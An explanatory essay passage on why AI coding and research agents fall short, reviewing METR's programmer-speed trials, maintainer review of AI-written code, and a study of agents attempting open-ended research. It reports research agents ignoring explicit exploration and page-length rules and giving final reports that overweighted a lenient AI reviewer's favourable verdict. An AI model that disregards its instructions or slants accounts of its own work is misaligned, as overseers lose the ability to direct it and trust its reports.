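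Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five, including unwritten project knowledge. One programmer complained that "AI doesn't pick the right location to make the edits". Another described a line of code that had to stay because of an odd case of compatibility with older versions, and said it was very hard to give the AI this kind of background.

The evidence for this explanation is much weaker than the evidence for the slowdown. It comes from the programmers' own reports, and the trial didn't vary how much background the AI received. Much of the delay could be due to the other four factors: the programmers' excessive optimism about AI, their expertise, the size of the projects and the unreliability of the AI's code. A trial could isolate the effect of missing background by supplying it in writing for some tasks and withholding it for others, as Agarwal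 and colleagues did with patients' histories.

Sometimes the AI had better local knowledge than the programmer. One programmer reported that Cursor had found a useful testing function in the project that they hadn't known existed. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and an agent that can search every line is probably better than most people at finding something that is written down.

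### Code that works but isn't acceptable

METR's *Research Update* (2025) gave an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two of the same projects. One task was to write a function that cuts up text without splitting an emoji. The agent worked without human help, and its code passed the original programmers' tests 38 per cent of the time. METR's researchers then reviewed 15 of the results by hand and judged that none could go into the project as it stood. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own and three lacked proper documentation.

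The test score was an incomplete objective because it measured only whether the code worked, and the projects also needed code that other people could maintain.

METR's researchers read all 18 task descriptions and believed that none required private knowledge. The projects were well documented and held their discussions in public. The agent could probably have learned much of what the reviewers wanted from neighbouring files, so at least part of the problem was that it failed to use information it could reach.

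These reviewers were not the projects' own maintainers, the people who decide which changes to accept. In a larger study, METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three projects to review 296 AI-written changes without telling them who or what had written them. The changes were attempts to solve problems from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real programming issues that uses automated tests to score solutions.

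The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68 per cent of them. METR therefore counted a 68 per cent approval rate as a score of 100, so an AI system with a 34 per cent approval rate would score 50. Even with this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests.

Some of the disagreement over the human changes may have arisen because the maintainers judged old problems without their usual automatic checks. But if maintainers reject nearly a third of the code their projects once accepted, a project's standard must depend partly on who is reviewing, so nobody could write all of it down for an agent.

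### What has changed with newer systems

The five language models in the maintainer study came out between 2024 and late 2025, and their faults became less serious over that period. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, many test failures gave way to changes that maintainers rejected only for poor code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mostly on quality.

*Are LLMs not getting better?*, a forum post, interprets the maintainers' approval rates as showing no progress for over a year. METR draws a weaker conclusion, that approval may have risen more slowly than test scores. That difference largely disappears when the comparison includes only language models that were the best available at release. The agents also had only one attempt each, without the feedback a human contributor would normally get, and METR thinks better prompting could remove many of the faults.

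The forum post adds that nobody had measured approval as carefully for any model newer than Sonnet 4.5. Cognition, a company that sells a coding agent, worked with more than 20 open-source maintainers to build a benchmark of 150 tasks. A solution passes only if it has no fault that a maintainer would block it for. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* reports that even the most capable systems struggle to meet this standard, but independent results would be more convincing than a vendor's own.

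METR also repeated the trial of programmers' speed, starting in August 2025. METR (2026) reports these results beside the original one:

| Programmers | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| 10 who returned for the second trial | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new recruits | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

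Both newer intervals include zero, so neither result establishes a gain by itself. METR still thinks it likely that AI now speeds these programmers up and that the trial underestimates the effect. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the programmers said they had held some tasks back from the trial because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI.

Leaving tasks out of a trial can hide a real benefit. If a programmer has ten two-hour tasks and AI halves the time for three of them, it saves 3 hours out of 20, or 15 per cent. If the programmer keeps those three tasks out of the trial, the measured saving is zero.

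Programmers' own estimates are much higher. In a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. The median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. Speed and value can differ because AI makes some unimportant jobs very quick, and judging whether a job is worth doing requires knowing the situation. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive display of their data in an hour when the project hardly needed one.

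METR doubts even the lower figures. Its own staff, who knew how badly programmers in the first trial had misjudged their speed, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR could check the public work of two of the seven people who made the largest claims, and was confident that both were exaggerating.

### Research that its own experts rejected

More recent agents have had longer and less clearly defined jobs. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the central questions from two unpublished papers about AI and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to run the model, separate credits for experiments, and web access. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the results as if for a leading conference.

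They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, including debugging rented computers and running hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven study collaborators who answered had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors. Instead, the agents did badly at judging what to try and when to give up. One planned to spend 36 to 48 hours exploring three methods, but settled on the first after five hours and ignored the other two.

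Missing information did not cause all of the failures. Both papers ran onto a tenth page despite a nine-page limit, and the agents ignored explicit rules about how long to explore. Kirgis and colleagues call this instruction drift.

The agents also had AI reviewers, which identified many of the flaws that the human experts later objected to, such as hand-picked examples. But the reviewers listed the worst flaws among many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. The agents responded to fundamental criticism by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, without changing the experiments. The AI reviewers may not be reliable judges of quality either. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, but both papers were bad, so nobody could tell whether it would have recognised a good one.

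Two papers is a very small sample. The experts knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. But repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software produced nearly all the same failures, so the choice of system probably doesn't explain them.

### When an agent should ask

People new to a job make up for missing context partly by asking questions. METR's coding experiments can't show whether agents would do the same, because the agents had one attempt and nobody to ask. Ren and colleagues' robot could ask, but in the food-sorting experiment it asked almost every time.

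A test that counts only helpful questions would favour an agent that asks about everything. A fairer one mixes complete tasks with tasks that lack a necessary fact. Suppose there are 50 of each, and an agent that doesn't ask about an incomplete task always guesses wrong:

| | Questions on incomplete tasks | Questions on complete tasks | Wrong guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 45 | 40 | 5 |
| Agent B | 30 | 5 | 20 |

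Agent A asks 50 more questions and avoids 15 wrong guesses, so it is the better choice if a wrong guess is worse than about 3.3 extra questions. That might be true of an agent that issues refunds but not of one that drafts emails for someone to check.

An agent can ask only about a gap it detects. In the compatibility example from the programmers' trial, an agent might delete the necessary line with complete confidence because nothing in the file shows that anyone depends on it. Training it to ask when it is uncertain wouldn't prevent this mistake.

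### Handing the work back to people

When an agent finishes or gets stuck, a person has to take over its work. In the 2025 trial, programmers accepted fewer than 44 per cent of Cursor's suggestions. Three-quarters of them said they read every line of AI-written code, and 56 per cent said they often had to make major changes. Becker and colleagues analysed recordings and found that when programmers could use AI, they spent about 9 per cent of their time checking and cleaning up its output.

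Repairing the agent's work can still be quicker than starting again. METR reviewed 15 results by hand and estimated that a person would need an average of 42 minutes to make each one acceptable, compared with an average of 78 minutes for the original tasks. The agent would therefore save the maintainer time only if explaining the task and understanding the unfamiliar code took less than about 36 minutes. METR calls its repair estimates very rough.

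The research agents handed over their work with mixed results. At the original deadline, they candidly reported that their own reviews amounted to a "Weak Reject" and listed what they would do with more time. An incoming doctor gets roughly the same kind of information from an I-PASS handover. But the agents' final reports gave too much weight to a favourable verdict from the most lenient AI reviewer. The papers were also so hard to read that Kirgis and colleagues asked for a rewrite, and one expert still found it "impossible to quickly distill what is noise and what is important".

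Programmers and researchers can take hours over such a handover. But an employee who takes over a refund dispute from an AI agent may have less than a minute before the customer expects a reply. The full transcript would show what the agent had promised and checked, but the employee would need those points in the first few lines.

### Missing information or missing involvement

There is a good case that agents fall short mostly because they lack information. Skilled people have the same trouble. When METR timed people on issues from a private software project, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the project's own maintainers. The contractors could presumably learn the project with time. Companies can connect agents to more of their records, let them keep better notes and give them feedback on their first attempts, which on this view should narrow the gap.

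The opposing view is that some context becomes relevant only to people involved in the situation. Suchman's photocopier users and Klein's fire commanders both relied on things they might never have thought to list in advance. The programmer with the compatibility problem may not have thought of it either until the AI made the wrong change. Access to more files can't supply facts like these, because nobody writes them down before noticing that they matter.

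The rejected research papers give this view only limited support. The agents had descriptions of the papers' worst flaws and failed to fix them, so better access to information wouldn't have been enough. But a competent researcher from another university would probably have seen that hand-picked examples were a serious problem. The agents seem to have lacked good judgment in general, which newer systems might acquire without being involved in anything.

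Feedback can partly make up for missing context, because people who can't list the relevant facts in advance can often recognise a mistake when they see one. When a maintainer explains why an odd line of code has to stay, that unwritten knowledge becomes a note the agent can use next time. This works well only if the first mistake does little harm and someone is checking closely enough to catch it.

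Researchers could test how much of the gap between AI agents and people comes from missing information. They could give an agent and a capable newcomer the same project records and feedback for a month, then ask maintainers to judge the work without knowing who did it. If the agent caught up with the newcomer, missing information would explain most of the gap. If it fell behind, the newcomer must have gained something from taking part or had better judgment.

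Authority differs from information and judgment because somebody has to grant it. An agent with access to every record in the office could find out that the manager hasn't approved a £300 refund, but the manager would still have to approve it.
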